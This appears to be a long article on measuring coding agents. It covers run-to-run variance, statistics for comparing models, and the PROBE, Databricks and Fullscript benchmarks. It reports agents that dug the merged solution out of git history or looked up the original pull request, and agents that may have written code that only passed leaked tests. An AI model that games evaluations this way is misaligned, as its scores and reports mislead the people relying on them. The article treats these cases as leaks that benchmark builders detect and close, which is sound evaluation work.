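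The effort setting made a large difference for some models. GPT-6 Sol fixed 6 bugs at its lowest setting and 29.3 at its highest. Yet GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both did worse than their GPT-5.6 predecessors. The harness may partly explain this, because the GPT-6 models needed a newer version of OpenAI's Codex than the older models had used.

Of the 105 bugs, 29 have never been fixed by any model. The count was 49 in late August, when two days of new runs brought it down to 44. A single lucky fix in any run permanently removes a bug from this list, so the count falls as runs accumulate even if models don't improve. Some bugs may remain unfixed because nothing in the code marks the behaviour as wrong, not because they are subtle. For example, if the billing company's accountants had asked for the leftover cents to go on the last instalment instead of the first, they would consider the old version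 a bug, but it would look sensible to an agent.

### One configuration, three different scores

Sonnet 5.5 at maximum effort scored 57 in its first run. Huryn repeated the run with the same model, prompt, harness, effort setting and judge, and the model scored 54. A third run scored 43, although it was the longest and most expensive of the three.

| Run | Editor extension, of 45 | Learning system, of 60 | Total | Time | Cost |
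|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 33 | 57 | 258 min | $154 |
| Second | 21 | 33 | 54 | 212 min | $116 |
| Third | 23 | 20 | 43 | 392 min | $193 |

The first two runs scored within three points of each other, but the third widened the range to 14 points.

Huryn has now run 36 configurations three times each, evidently leaving out two small open models that scored zero every time. The gap between a configuration's best and worst run was 1 or 2 points in four cases, 3 to 5 points in nineteen, and 6 or more in thirteen. The gap doesn't consistently rise or fall with effort. The gaps for Opus 5.5, from the lowest effort setting to the highest, were 6, 1, 1, 2 and 4 points, and those for Sonnet 5.5 were 3, 10, 5, 5 and 14.

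Runs with similar totals can also fix different bugs. Sonnet 5.5's first two runs both fixed 49 of the bugs, and each fixed several that the other missed, 13 in all. The older Sonnet 5 fixed 9 bugs at each of two effort settings, but only 4 were the same.

The ranges give a rough estimate of how reliable a single run is. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range of three runs is 1.69 standard deviations. The average range across the 36 configurations is 5.2 points, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 3.1 × √2, or 4.4 points. Two equally good configurations, run once each, would differ by more than 4 points over a third of the time, and by more than 8 points about 7% of the time.

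A standard rule of thumb gives the number of runs that each configuration needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap *d*, at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* ≈ 16*σ*² / *d*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of a single run. With *σ* = 3.1, detecting a gap of 10 points takes two runs of each configuration, a gap of 5 points about six, and a gap of 3 points about 17. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, 17 runs would cost over $2,600. These numbers are approximate, because the calculation uses the same *σ* for every configuration and Huryn warns that three runs give a very noisy estimate of spread.

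A single run of a benchmark can therefore show that Sonnet 5.5 is better than Haiku 4.5, but it can't rank models with similar scores. Even three runs leave some doubt about which model is best, because Sonnet 5.5's worst run was below GPT-6 Astra's average. Adding two more runs raised the score in 18 cases and lowered it in 17, by a median of 1.8 points, so first runs aren't biased in general. But the model that leads after one run has probably had some luck, and Sonnet 5.5's score fell from 57 to 51.3 when the two runs were added.

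Part of this variance comes from the benchmark's design. An agent looks for all the bugs in a codebase in one session, so an early decision about what to read or when to stop can affect many of them. If chance had affected each bug independently, the 13 bugs on which Sonnet 5.5's first two runs differed would imply a standard deviation of only about 2.5 points, and a third run as low as 43 would have been very unlikely. A benchmark that starts a new session for every task may have a steadier total, because bad luck on one task doesn't carry over to the next.

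Repeating a run also doesn't reveal a difference in set-up. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 15, 13 and 17 through Alibaba's service, but averaged 10.7 through an outside host that stored the model's numbers at lower precision. The lower precision may not be the cause, because on the first outside run the harness repeatedly ran out of room for the conversation and replaced the earlier part with a summary, which never happened on Alibaba's service. A team that records only the model's name could easily mistake such a difference for random variation or a difference between models.

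### Luu's fifty runs

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu measured how conclusions change as the number of runs grows. Some of Luu's colleagues had recommended "caveman mode", an instruction that makes a model write in very short phrases to save money. Luu had an agent build three small benchmarks, each of which took about 15 seconds of typing, and compared GPT-5.5 with and without the instruction. In the first benchmark, GPT-5.5 has to make a piece of code run faster, and a speed-up of 1 means no change.

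| Runs averaged | Speed-up, caveman | Speed-up, standard | Cost, caveman | Cost, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.027 | 0.987 | $12.10 | $23.10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | $12.45 | $40.38 |
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.01 | $17.97 | $24.21 |

The apparent saving went from 48% after one run to 69% after two, and settled at 26% after fifty. The effect on quality was even less clear. Luu estimated a 96% probability that caveman mode produced faster code on this benchmark, but only a 17% probability that it did better on a second optimisation task and a 4% probability that it did better at writing a program to play a board game. After trying more models and effort levels, Luu decided the difference was too small to bother with.

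On the first benchmark, the standard deviation between runs of GPT-5.5 at very high effort was 0.075. Among all the GPT models and settings Luu had tried, the best averaged 1.055 and the worst 0.986, a gap of 0.069, which is smaller than that standard deviation. By the rule of thumb above, it would take about 19 runs of each to detect that gap reliably. Max Bittker, who runs a startup that builds training environments for models, told Luu that it is easy to be amazed by a new model and then find out you were still using the old one.

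The disagreement between the three benchmarks is real, so more runs would not have corrected a choice based on the first one alone. GPT-5.4 produced better results than GPT-5.5 on the first optimisation task and clearly worse ones on the board game. Bug Hunt Bench has the same limit, because even a perfectly measured score covers only 105 bugs in two programs.

### Real fixes that earn no points

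Agents also fix real defects that nobody planted. Sonnet 5.5 fixed 28, 21 and 30 of these in its three runs, with the most in its lowest-scoring run. GPT-6 Luna scored 4 at both low and medium effort, but it also fixed nine unplanted defects at low effort and none at medium. Huryn publishes these counts but leaves them out of the score. Points for extra fixes would reward volume, because unplanted defects have no answer key or upper limit and some models report long lists of real but irrelevant problems.

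That is a reasonable rule for a leaderboard, but a team choosing an agent for its own code might care a lot about the extra fixes. Their value is hard to judge. Alperen Keles, a software-testing researcher, filed more than 500 bug reports in a month, most of them sorted by hand. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (2026), Keles wonders how much such bugs can matter if billions of people have used the software without hitting them.

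### PROBE and the bugs that maintainers fix

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how far the bugs that agents find overlap with those that maintainers go on to fix. The researchers, from the company LogicStar.ai and ETH Zurich, took 20 public repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025 and looked at what their maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Language models found 4,296 bug-fixing commits among 13,254 and extracted 4,763 candidate bugs from them. The researchers then dropped duplicates, bugs whose code they could not trace back to the old version, and bugs introduced later. This left 2,457 bugs, none of them planted, that were all in the old code at the same time.

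An agent gets the old code but not its later history, has no internet access, and reports the bugs it finds without fixing them. A script discards pairs of one finding and one known bug that are obviously unrelated. For the remaining pairs, a model judges whether fixing the cause of one would also fix the other. On a sample with 67 expert-confirmed matches, this model found about 98% of them and was almost never wrong when it declared a match.

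Agents that audited a whole repository in one session reported only a few bugs and found under 1% of the known ones. Paina and colleagues therefore divided the repositories into 740 small groups of files and gave each group its own session, which raised the share of known bugs found roughly tenfold.

| Configuration | Known bugs found | Findings that match a known bug | Findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
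| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 20.8% | 6.7% | 8,285 | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, very high effort | 17.3% | 7.1% | 6,636 | $131 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high effort | 15.2% | 8.1% | 5,019 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium effort | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3,472 | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 5.3% | 6.5% | 2,027 | $8 |

The first two columns of figures show recall and precision. Models achieved higher recall mainly by reporting more bugs, while precision varied little. No configuration exceeded 20.8% recall or 8.1% precision.

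On Bug Hunt Bench, where agents work through a whole codebase in one session, GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 4% of the planted bugs at low effort and 9% at medium. It found a similar share of bugs in PROBE (5% and 8%) when the work was divided up for it. Agents do better on Bug Hunt Bench than in PROBE's undivided audits, perhaps because the warning about planted bugs gives them a reason to keep looking. Traces of the reversed fixes may also help.

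Agents can have low precision in PROBE even when the bugs they report are real. Paina and colleagues sampled 100 findings from each of nine models and had a panel of models check them by trying to demonstrate each bug on realistic input. The panel confirmed 84% of the findings that matched no known bug. People also graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. Excluding findings that either side judged inconclusive, they agreed with the panel 93% of the time.

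Maintainers will go on fixing bugs from the old code for years, which explains part of the mismatch but not all of it. From the rate of fixes so far, the researchers estimate that an agent that found exactly the bugs maintainers fix within five to ten years would reach only 26% to 47% precision today. But if the agents' precision holds for later fixes, only 21% to 27% of their findings will match anything that maintainers fix within ten years. At the current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would still be unfixed a decade later.

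Agents also tend to find different kinds of bug from those the maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic and faulty comparisons make up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing case for a kind of input the program should accept, makes up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Paina and colleagues suggest that people notice bugs when a program visibly fails or doesn't behave as documented, while agents reading the code pick up small errors of logic. The agents' findings resemble each other much more than they resemble the maintainers' fixes. Even within a single type of bug, the findings from two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes.

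PROBE's answer key contains mistakes. A model reviewed all 2,457 bugs and rejected 209, for example because the code was not defective or because the bug had appeared after the snapshot. The researchers checked 100 of the bugs themselves and rejected 12. The model had rejected 17 of the same 100, and only six bugs were on both lists. Because the two reviews agreed so little about which entries were wrong, the researchers kept the whole set.

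PROBE's repositories have about one known bug for every 460 lines of code. Huryn planted one for every 620 lines in the editor extension and one for every 1,000 in the learning system. If those two programs are like PROBE's repositories, they contain more natural bugs than planted ones, so it isn't surprising that agents keep finding the natural ones. A team testing agents this way on its own code can ask its maintainers which of the extra fixes they would want and add those bugs to the answer key. It would have to do this for every model's findings, because adding only one model's would favour that model, just as Yang's collection of failures works against the model that supplied them.

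## Databricks: a benchmark from a company's merged pull requests

Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing data, built a benchmark from its own codebase of several million lines. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase* (Databricks, July 2026) describes how the company's engineers turned merged pull requests into tasks and compared models and harnesses by quality and cost. According to The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine* (2026), Databricks built its own benchmark because of contamination and because public tasks differ from the company's code, which spans more than ten languages, including Python, Go, TypeScript, Scala and Rust.

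### Which pull requests became tasks

The engineers kept a pull request only if it was recent, self-contained and representative of the company's work, and had a human author and good tests. Recent changes carry less risk of contamination and lost dependencies. Self-contained changes touch only a few modules, so a short brief can describe them. If a model had written the change, the reference fix and tests might reflect its coding style, which could favour that model when it was tested on the benchmark.

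The conditions also conflict. The engineers could choose tasks from every language and every part of the system, but only among changes that were already tidy. Suppose the billing company from the earlier example switched from whole cents to tenths of a cent. That change would affect invoices, the ledger, customer emails and monthly reports, some of them without tests. These filters would remove it, even though agents might differ most on this kind of work. High scores on the remaining tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent handles such a change.

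The requirement of a human author will become harder to meet as agents write more of the code. *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* reports that coding agents have raised the output of some Databricks teams about tenfold. If a hypothetical company merged 2,000 pull requests a year and agents wrote four in five of them, only 400 would have human authors. At SWE-bench's yield of one task per 41 pull requests, those 400 would give about ten tasks, and the benchmark would have no others if the company also required changes from the past year.

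The remaining human-written changes may also be unusual. Developers who have agents will tend to write code themselves when they don't trust an agent with it, or when the change is too small to be worth explaining. A benchmark of such changes becomes less and less like the work that agents are given. A company could instead include AI-written changes, have a person rewrite the tests, and record which model wrote each change. It could then check whether any model does suspiciously well on its own past work.

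### Rewriting the briefs and the tests

A pull request's description is usually a bad brief for an agent because it explains the solution to reviewers. In the billing example, it might read "Give the leftover cents to the first instalments in `split_invoice`", which reveals where the bug is and how to fix it. Databricks' engineers rewrote the descriptions to state the goal without the solution. They also hid the tests from the agent and checked every candidate by hand.

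Some of the tests required one exact string. Suppose a billing test required the error message "Invoice total must be positive". An agent whose code rejected the same invoice with "Total must be above zero" would fail, although nobody had told it what wording to use. The engineers rewrote such tests to check behaviour, so this one would check only that the code rejects the invoice. According to Zencoder (2026), a company that sells coding agents, SWE-Bench Pro instead puts the required names and interfaces in the brief.

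Rewriting a test can also make it too lenient. After editing one, the builder should rerun it on the base commit, the reference fix, and at least one deliberately wrong change to make sure it still rejects incorrect code. The manual work was probably worthwhile, given how many overly strict tests OpenAI's audits have found in public benchmarks.

Databricks graded only by tests. It decided against a model judge on the grounds that judges tend to score answers that sound good higher than correct ones. Using only tests avoids the differences between judges that complicate Huryn's leaderboard, but the score doesn't reflect anything the tests don't check, such as readability.

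Someone who rewrites a brief already knows the fix, so the rewritten brief is often clearer than the request a developer would have made at the time. In *Smart Routing in Unity AI Gateway*, Mathur, Zhou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this about benchmarks in general, calling the tasks "unusually well-behaved". They write that developers at Databricks typically open with a symptom or a rough intention, and often reuse a session for several unrelated requests.

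Databricks' benchmark scores agents on clear, single assignments, so an agent that is good at working out what a vague request means gets little credit for it. Engineers' sessions with agents are often more varied. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) studied 4,782 agent sessions of working engineers, using data from the toolmaker JetBrains. In the third of sessions with at least three user messages, people switched between asking questions about the code, planning, requesting reviews and refactoring. Three public collections of long sessions showed markedly different patterns, so the researchers conclude that no single mix of activities is realistic for everyone. Meta's Harvest stays closer to its own developers' habits by keeping their original prompts. Jha and colleagues found that these prompts often point to a written plan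 or give the exact path of a file.

### The merged solution in the repository's history

At one point the scores on Databricks' benchmark looked too high. The agents had searched the repository's history, found the merged solution and used it, as Claude Code had done in Badertdinov's runs.

After checking out an older commit in the version-control program Git, an agent can still reach later commits through branches and tags, the local record of the branches on the company's server, and the reflog, a local log of where each branch has pointed. A commit that none of these lead to stays on disk until Git prunes it, and an agent can list such commits with one command.

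Databricks removed the entire history before each run. That closes the leak, but developers often use the history to learn why a strange line of code exists, and it is sensible for an agent to check it before editing. Superconductor, which also benchmarks coding agents, removes only part of the history. Its cleanup step keeps the base commit and everything before it, deletes all other refs and remotes, empties the reflog and prunes whatever is left over. Agents can then read earlier commits without seeing later ones. Superconductor introduced this step after finding 12 runs in which agents had cheated, ten by Grok 4.5 and two by Composer 2.5. In one work log, an agent used GitHub's command-line tool to look for the original pull request.

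A leak can change the ranking of models as well as inflate their scores, because some models look for the answer more often than others. Cursor ran models with open access and then in a sealed environment. With open access, Opus 4.7 at low effort scored 75.9% and GPT-5.5 at medium effort scored 75.3%. In the sealed environment, Opus 4.7 fell to 72.6% and GPT-5.5 only to 74.2%, which put GPT-5.5 ahead. Opus 4.6 at high effort lost less than a point. Cursor doesn't recommend sealing every benchmark, since some are meant to test how well an agent uses the surrounding information.

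Databricks noticed its leak because the scores were implausibly high. A leak that raised a weak model's score from 50% to 60% would go unnoticed, so benchmark builders can't rely on surprising scores to reveal leaks. It is safer to search everything the agent can access for distinctive lines from the reference fix and the hidden tests, and to read a few complete logs before paying for the full set of runs.

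### Zencoder's leaked tests

That advice would have helped Zencoder. Its evaluators, Andrew Filev and Dmitry Krasnov, spent about $50,000 on experiments in early 2026, including about $20,000 on runs with a fault they hadn't noticed. They were using the public SWE-Bench Pro, but the same thing could happen to a company testing agents on its own repository.

Filev and Krasnov ran the tasks with Harbor, an open-source tool for running agent benchmarks. A bug in the code connecting Harbor to SWE-Bench Pro gave agents the fail-to-pass tests, which should have been hidden. The task descriptions in these runs were also minimal, whereas the standard ones specify names and interfaces in detail. After finding the bug, they ran the standard version too. The table shows seven of their fifteen configurations, with each one's rank in brackets.

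| Model | Standard set-up | Short brief, leaked tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% (1) | 76.6% (2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% (3) | 62.3% (5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% (4) | 78.9% (1) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.6% (7) | 45.9% (13) |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2% (10) | 59.7% (6) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 46.9% (11) | 48.9% (12) |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 41.1% (15) | 32.6% (15) |

The gap between the best and worst models grew from 12 points to 46. Sonnet 4.6 rose from fourth place to first, and Gemini 3 Pro dropped six places. Three of the fifteen configurations scored lower than in the standard set-up even though they could see the tests, presumably because they lacked the detailed description. Since the tests and the descriptions changed together, it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed. Running the detailed descriptions with the leaked tests would have separated the two effects.

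Filev and Krasnov came to see the faulty version as informative because it resembles a common situation, in which an automated check fails and a developer gets a short description and the failing tests. They add that its ranking of the models matches what developers say about them on social media. The resemblance is real, but they noticed it only after seeing the results, and agreement with popular opinion is weak support for a benchmark meant to test such opinions. The agents could also read the tests that would grade them, so some may have written code that passed those tests and did little else.

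The bug came to light when one of OpenAI's Codex models refused to continue because the tests shouldn't have been there. Such refusals were partly why GPT-5.2-Codex scored 11 points below the ordinary GPT-5.2 in the faulty runs. GPT-5.3-Codex at first returned empty solutions for about 20% of tasks, so the evaluators added an instruction saying that anything suspicious was part of the task. Such an instruction may be necessary to finish a run, but an evaluator who includes it from the start will miss warnings like the refusal that exposed this bug. In a separate fault, Google's command-line harness crashed on some repositories without reporting an error, which made Gemini's first scores about 15% too low.

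### Whether any model has trained on the tasks

Databricks says that no model has trained on the tasks in its benchmark, and Mathur and colleagues add that no AI lab has had access to it. This is plausible for the exact tasks, because the code is private and the changes were recent. A model that finished training before a change was merged can't have learned from it.

That protection weakens as new models come out, because each has more recent training data than the last. Agents from outside providers also send parts of the code to those providers during both ordinary development and benchmark runs. Databricks can't directly observe whether a provider follows its terms on reusing that code. The risk differs between models, because a company can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines without sending code to its developer.

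Databricks also develops open-source software, including the data-processing system Apache Spark, which its founders created. Any model that has read Spark's public code will know many of the names and conventions that Databricks' engineers use, even if it has never seen the private repository. Filev and Krasnov make a similar point about SWE-Bench Pro, whose design is meant to keep its tasks out of training data, although the models still know the repositories. This familiarity also helps models in daily work at Databricks, so it doesn't make the scores wrong for Databricks, but another company shouldn't expect the same scores on less familiar code.

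The claim would be false if it meant that models haven't practised on similar tasks. Developers now train models on many collected pull requests with tests, as the cline-bench project does openly. A model may therefore be better at small, tested changes than at other programming, and keeping the benchmark private doesn't prevent that.

A company can test for direct memorisation by giving a model the brief without the repository and asking which file needs changing. If the model often names obscure files that the briefs don't hint at, it has probably seen the code.

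### Cost per task and price per token

Databricks' configurations fell into three groups.

| Pass rate | Models |
|---|---|
| 82–90% | Opus 4.8, GLM 5.2, GPT-5.5 in some configurations |
| 71–82% | Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 |
| 51–60% | GPT-5.4-mini, Haiku 4.5 |

The upper two groups meet at 82%, so the border between them is somewhat arbitrary. The 11-point gap below them looks more meaningful.

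GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, drew attention because it statistically tied with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and cost about a third less per task ($1.28 against $1.94). Snowflake, a Databricks competitor, also tested GLM 5.2, comparing it with the slightly older Opus 4.7. The Decoder reports that Snowflake found the two models nearly tied and GLM far cheaper.

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A task's cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, which varies a great deal, though buyers often compare models by price per token alone. Sonnet 5's tokens are cheaper than Opus 4.8's, but Sonnet read more and worked longer, using 1.9 times as many tokens. It solved 81% of the tasks, while Opus solved 87%. If both models use the same mix of input and output, Sonnet's tokens would have to cost less than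 53% as much as Opus's (1 ÷ 1.9) for its average task to be cheaper. Because Sonnet also solves fewer tasks, its tokens would have to cost less than 49% as much for its cost per solved task to be lower.

The same thing happens outside coding. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about electronic circuits, compares two Gemini 4 models that have the same price per token, but one writes about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) compares settings by cost per correct answer, which is equivalent to the cost per solved task that RepoGauge recommends.

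The harness affects the number of tokens as much as the model does. At each step of an agent's work, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, including the files the agent has read and the output of its commands. Wendell and colleagues note that the user's request is a negligible part of this. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but they still charge again at every step for any long instructions or verbose output the harness adds.

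Databricks ran several models both in their makers' harnesses and in Pi, a minimal harness that works with many models. In one test, Pi sent about a third as much context as Claude Code. With Opus 4.8 at high effort, tasks cost 2.08 times as much in Claude Code as in Pi, and the pass rate was 87% in Claude Code and 85% in Pi. GPT-5.5 used 1,235,000 tokens in OpenAI's Codex and 665,000 in Pi.

This complicates the comparison between GLM and Opus. The $1.94 for Opus appears to be its cost per task in Claude Code, and the $1.28 for GLM its cost in Pi. If so, Opus in Pi cost about $0.93 per task, less than GLM, and changing the harness would have saved more than changing the model. Opus solved two percentage points fewer tasks in Pi, but that difference may be due to chance. If it is real, Claude Code solves two more tasks in every hundred for about $101 more, or roughly $50 per extra solution,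 which could easily be worth it for the developer time saved.

Pi's advantage may be smaller in everyday use. The benchmark's task descriptions are clear, and a harness like Pi, which gives the model little guidance, might do worse when the request is vague.

### A tie without a number of tasks

The post's text doesn't give the number of tasks, so outsiders can't work out how close GLM and Opus are. "Statistically tied" means only that the data don't show a difference, and even very unequal models will be statistically tied on a small enough benchmark.

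Suppose two models each solve 87% of *n* tasks, attempting each task once. If their results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.87 × 0.13 / *n*)

The margin of error on the gap between two models is 13 percentage points with 50 tasks, 9 points with 100, and just under 5 with 400. GLM could therefore be nine points worse than Opus on a 100-task benchmark and still appear tied. By the same method, the six-point gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 becomes clear only at about 285 tasks. Because the models attempted the same tasks, Databricks could get narrower margins by comparing them task by task, but readers would need the individual results to do so.

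An evaluator can publish its task count without revealing anything about private code, and others do. *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, lists 132, 66 and 124 tasks for its three components, with three attempts at each task. Fullscript, a company that compared harnesses on its own code, reports 36 tasks.

### What Databricks did with the results

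Databricks concluded that it was time to use open models as "daily drivers for coding". Developers who tried GLM in internal pilots had also liked it. The Decoder called GLM the company's new default in its headline, a stronger claim than Databricks made in its post. A month later, Wendell and colleagues wrote that the benchmark had led them to roll GLM out to developers alongside other models.

The company also sorted its engineers' coding requests by complexity, classing 61% as medium, about 19% as low and only 12% as high. The most expensive models had been the default for all of them, and the company decided to send simpler work to cheaper models.

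In August Databricks released Smart Routing, which chooses a model for each task automatically. A small model reads the task description and estimates what kind of work it is, and a fixed policy then picks a cheaper or more expensive model. Mathur and colleagues report that Smart Routing did better on the internal benchmark than any single model, at 65% of Opus 5's cost per task. They caution against relying too much on such results, because the router's choice is fixed after the first message, and real first messages are less precise than the benchmark's briefs. Databricks benefits commercially from the finding that no single provider is best, because it hosts models from many providers for its customers and offers the gateway to them free.

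The benchmark has also helped Databricks decide against new models. Databricks found that Opus 5.0 cost more than Opus 4.8 without a matching gain. Similarly, the payments company Stripe didn't offer Opus 4.7 to its developers because its own tests showed that the model cost more than Opus 4.6 and was not meaningfully better. These decisions need less precision than a ranking, because a company that already has a good model only has to check whether a new one is clearly better or cheaper, and can keep its current model when the answer is uncertain.

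### The November scores

Databricks still runs the benchmark and publishes the results in its AI Index. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 had reached 93.1% by November 2026. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 89.1%, but GPT-6 Luna cost $0.05 per task and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $1.62.

The index still doesn't give the number of tasks, so it can only be guessed from the percentages. If every model attempted every task once, the smallest benchmark that could produce both 93.1% and 89.1% has 101 tasks, with 94 and 90 solved. At that size, the open models lead Opus 5.5 by four tasks, which could easily be chance. Repeated attempts would allow other totals.

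The November scores also aren't directly comparable with those from July. Databricks now says it builds the benchmark from records of its engineers' requests to models, whereas the July version came from merged pull requests. It reports each model's results in only one harness, Claude Code or Codex, whichever gives the better combination of quality and cost. Picking the better of two noisy results raises a score a little, even when the harnesses are equally good.

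The general index that Artificial Analysis (2026) released in October of the same autumn ranks the models very differently, with Opus 5.5 first at 58 points. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports scores of 32 for both GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Only a quarter of the index is coding, so the two rankings don't contradict each other. But a 26-point deficit on the index and a small lead on Databricks' benchmark suggest that Databricks' tasks have become too easy to separate the best models. At 93%, few unsolved tasks remain, and some of those may have faulty tests. The benchmark can still identify cheap models that are good enough for well-specified, well-tested changes. To find out whether Opus 5.5 is worth its higher price on harder work, Databricks would need to add some of the sprawling changes that its filters removed.

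## Fullscript: what 36 tasks can and cannot show

In 2026 Fullscript, a health-software company, built a benchmark like Databricks' from its own repository, but also reported the benchmark's size (36 tasks) and most of the counts. Chance could explain most of the differences it found between configurations. A few conclusions hold up, and the published figures are detailed enough to work out which.

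The repository contains a service that turns a patient's questionnaire answers and lab results into a written interpretation like one a practitioner would write. Another program reads its output and expects a fixed format. A bad change could produce unsafe advice or break the other program without any visible error. The team wanted to know which configuration was most useful per dollar on this code under these constraints.

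### Routine tasks and tasks with a trap

The team sorted six months of merged commits by the part of the system they affected, then chose tasks in eight families to match. Safety rules and recommendation logic got the most tasks and infrastructure got few, while changes to the output format got extra weight because they are risky. The agent has to change code in 23 of the tasks. In the other 13 it reviews code, answers a question about the repository or plans a design, because much of a developer's work never ends up in a commit. Commits can't show how common such work is, so the team must have estimated its share of the 36 tasks itself.

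There are two kinds of code task. Coverage tasks are the small, routine changes that make up most of the job. Each boundary task contains a hidden trap, such as a rule that applies across several parts of the system. In the billing example, a boundary task might be to support instalments in yen, which has no cents. An agent could get the arithmetic right and still break the monthly report, which requires two decimal places.

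Fullscript put every code task through the three checks described earlier. The other 13 tasks have no tests. To pass one of these, an answer must follow the required format, match enough of a hidden checklist and include every item marked critical. An Anthropic model judges the free text and might favour Anthropic's own models.

### Partial credit

Each attempt gets the usual verdict, resolved or not, and a value score from 0 to 100 that estimates how much of an engineer's work it has done. A change that edits the right file and passes half the hidden tests might leave twenty minutes of work, while one that touches nothing relevant leaves all of it. Most of the value score comes from steps like editing the right file and passing tests, and the rest comes from checks on the output format, coverage of the expected outputs, and similarity to the reference fix. A change that violates clinical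 safety or the format that other programs rely on gets a value score of zero, even if it passes the tests.

Partial credit needs careful design. In the billing example, an empty change passes two of the three tests, so counting all of them would reward an agent for doing nothing. Giving credit for similarity to the reference solution would penalize Agent 2, whose solution was correct but gave the leftover cents to the last instalments instead of the first.

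The team first ran three of Anthropic's Claude models in Claude Code, once per task.

| Model | Resolved, of 36 | Mean value score | "Cost/run" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 89.4 | $3.91 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21 | 88.6 | $8.92 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 84.9 | $1.64 |

Fullscript emphasises how close the three models are, but their mean value scores are within 4.5 points of each other largely because of how the score works. If resolved attempts scored about 100, then unresolved ones averaged about 73 for every model. The mean value score is then about 73 plus 27 times the resolved rate, so it adds almost nothing to the comparison beyond the resolved rate. It also shrinks the differences between models. Sonnet resolved 17 percentage points more of the tasks than Haiku, but its mean value score is only 4.5 points higher.

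Averaging weakens the safety rule too. A zero lowers the mean over 36 tasks by 2.8 points, and an ordinary failure that scores 73 lowers it by 0.75. A model that made one dangerous change and did everything else perfectly would still outscore one that made no dangerous changes but narrowly failed four tasks. *Why green tests stopped meaning shipped*, an earlier Fullscript post on testing its products, recommends tracking severity separately so that an average can't hide an unacceptable risk. The benchmark post doesn't report how many attempts scored zero, which may matter more than the mean for a clinical service. The means allow at most three zeros for Sonnet and five for Haiku.

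### The precision of 22 out of 36

The team then added two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Qwen3 Coder Next. These couldn't load the skills (packs of extra instructions) that the Claude models had used, so the team reran the Claude models without skills.

| Model | Resolved, of 36 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 24 |
| GLM-5 | 20 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 15 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 14 |

Opus was now ahead of Sonnet. Over both rounds, Opus resolved 47 of 72 attempts and Sonnet 46.

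A standard way to express the uncertainty is to treat the 36 tasks as a random draw from a large pool of similar work. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over the whole pool. For a resolved rate *p* on *n* tasks it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 22 out of 36, *p* is 0.61 and the standard error is 8.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 16 points, either way, from roughly 45% to 77%. This interval is only a guide because Fullscript chose its tasks deliberately, not at random. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, but tasks from the same module may succeed or fail together, in which case they provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. On one reading test with many questions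 per passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can make the adjustment.

The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that works poorly for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many benchmarks with known true scores and found that with 100 tasks, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software provides, or a simple Bayesian one. For 22 out of 36, Wilson gives 45% to 75%, nearly the same as the usual formula. The choice matters much more near 0% and 100%. Sonnet resolved all five code-review tasks and Qwen resolved none. The usual formula gives both results a margin of error of zero, while Wilson gives 57% to 100% for Sonnet and 0% to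 43% for Qwen.

By the same formula as for Databricks, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 23 points, or eight of the 36 tasks, if their results are independent. An evaluator would need about 350 tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 60% and 70%. Fullscript hopes its benchmark will replace arguments about whether something "looks better" with statements like "v2 beats v1 by 8%", but 8% of this suite is about three tasks.

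### Two harnesses on the same tasks

Every configuration attempts the same tasks, so the results aren't independent, and an evaluator can compare two configurations task by task. This is called a paired comparison. A task that is hard for every configuration lowers both scores, so its effect cancels out in the difference.

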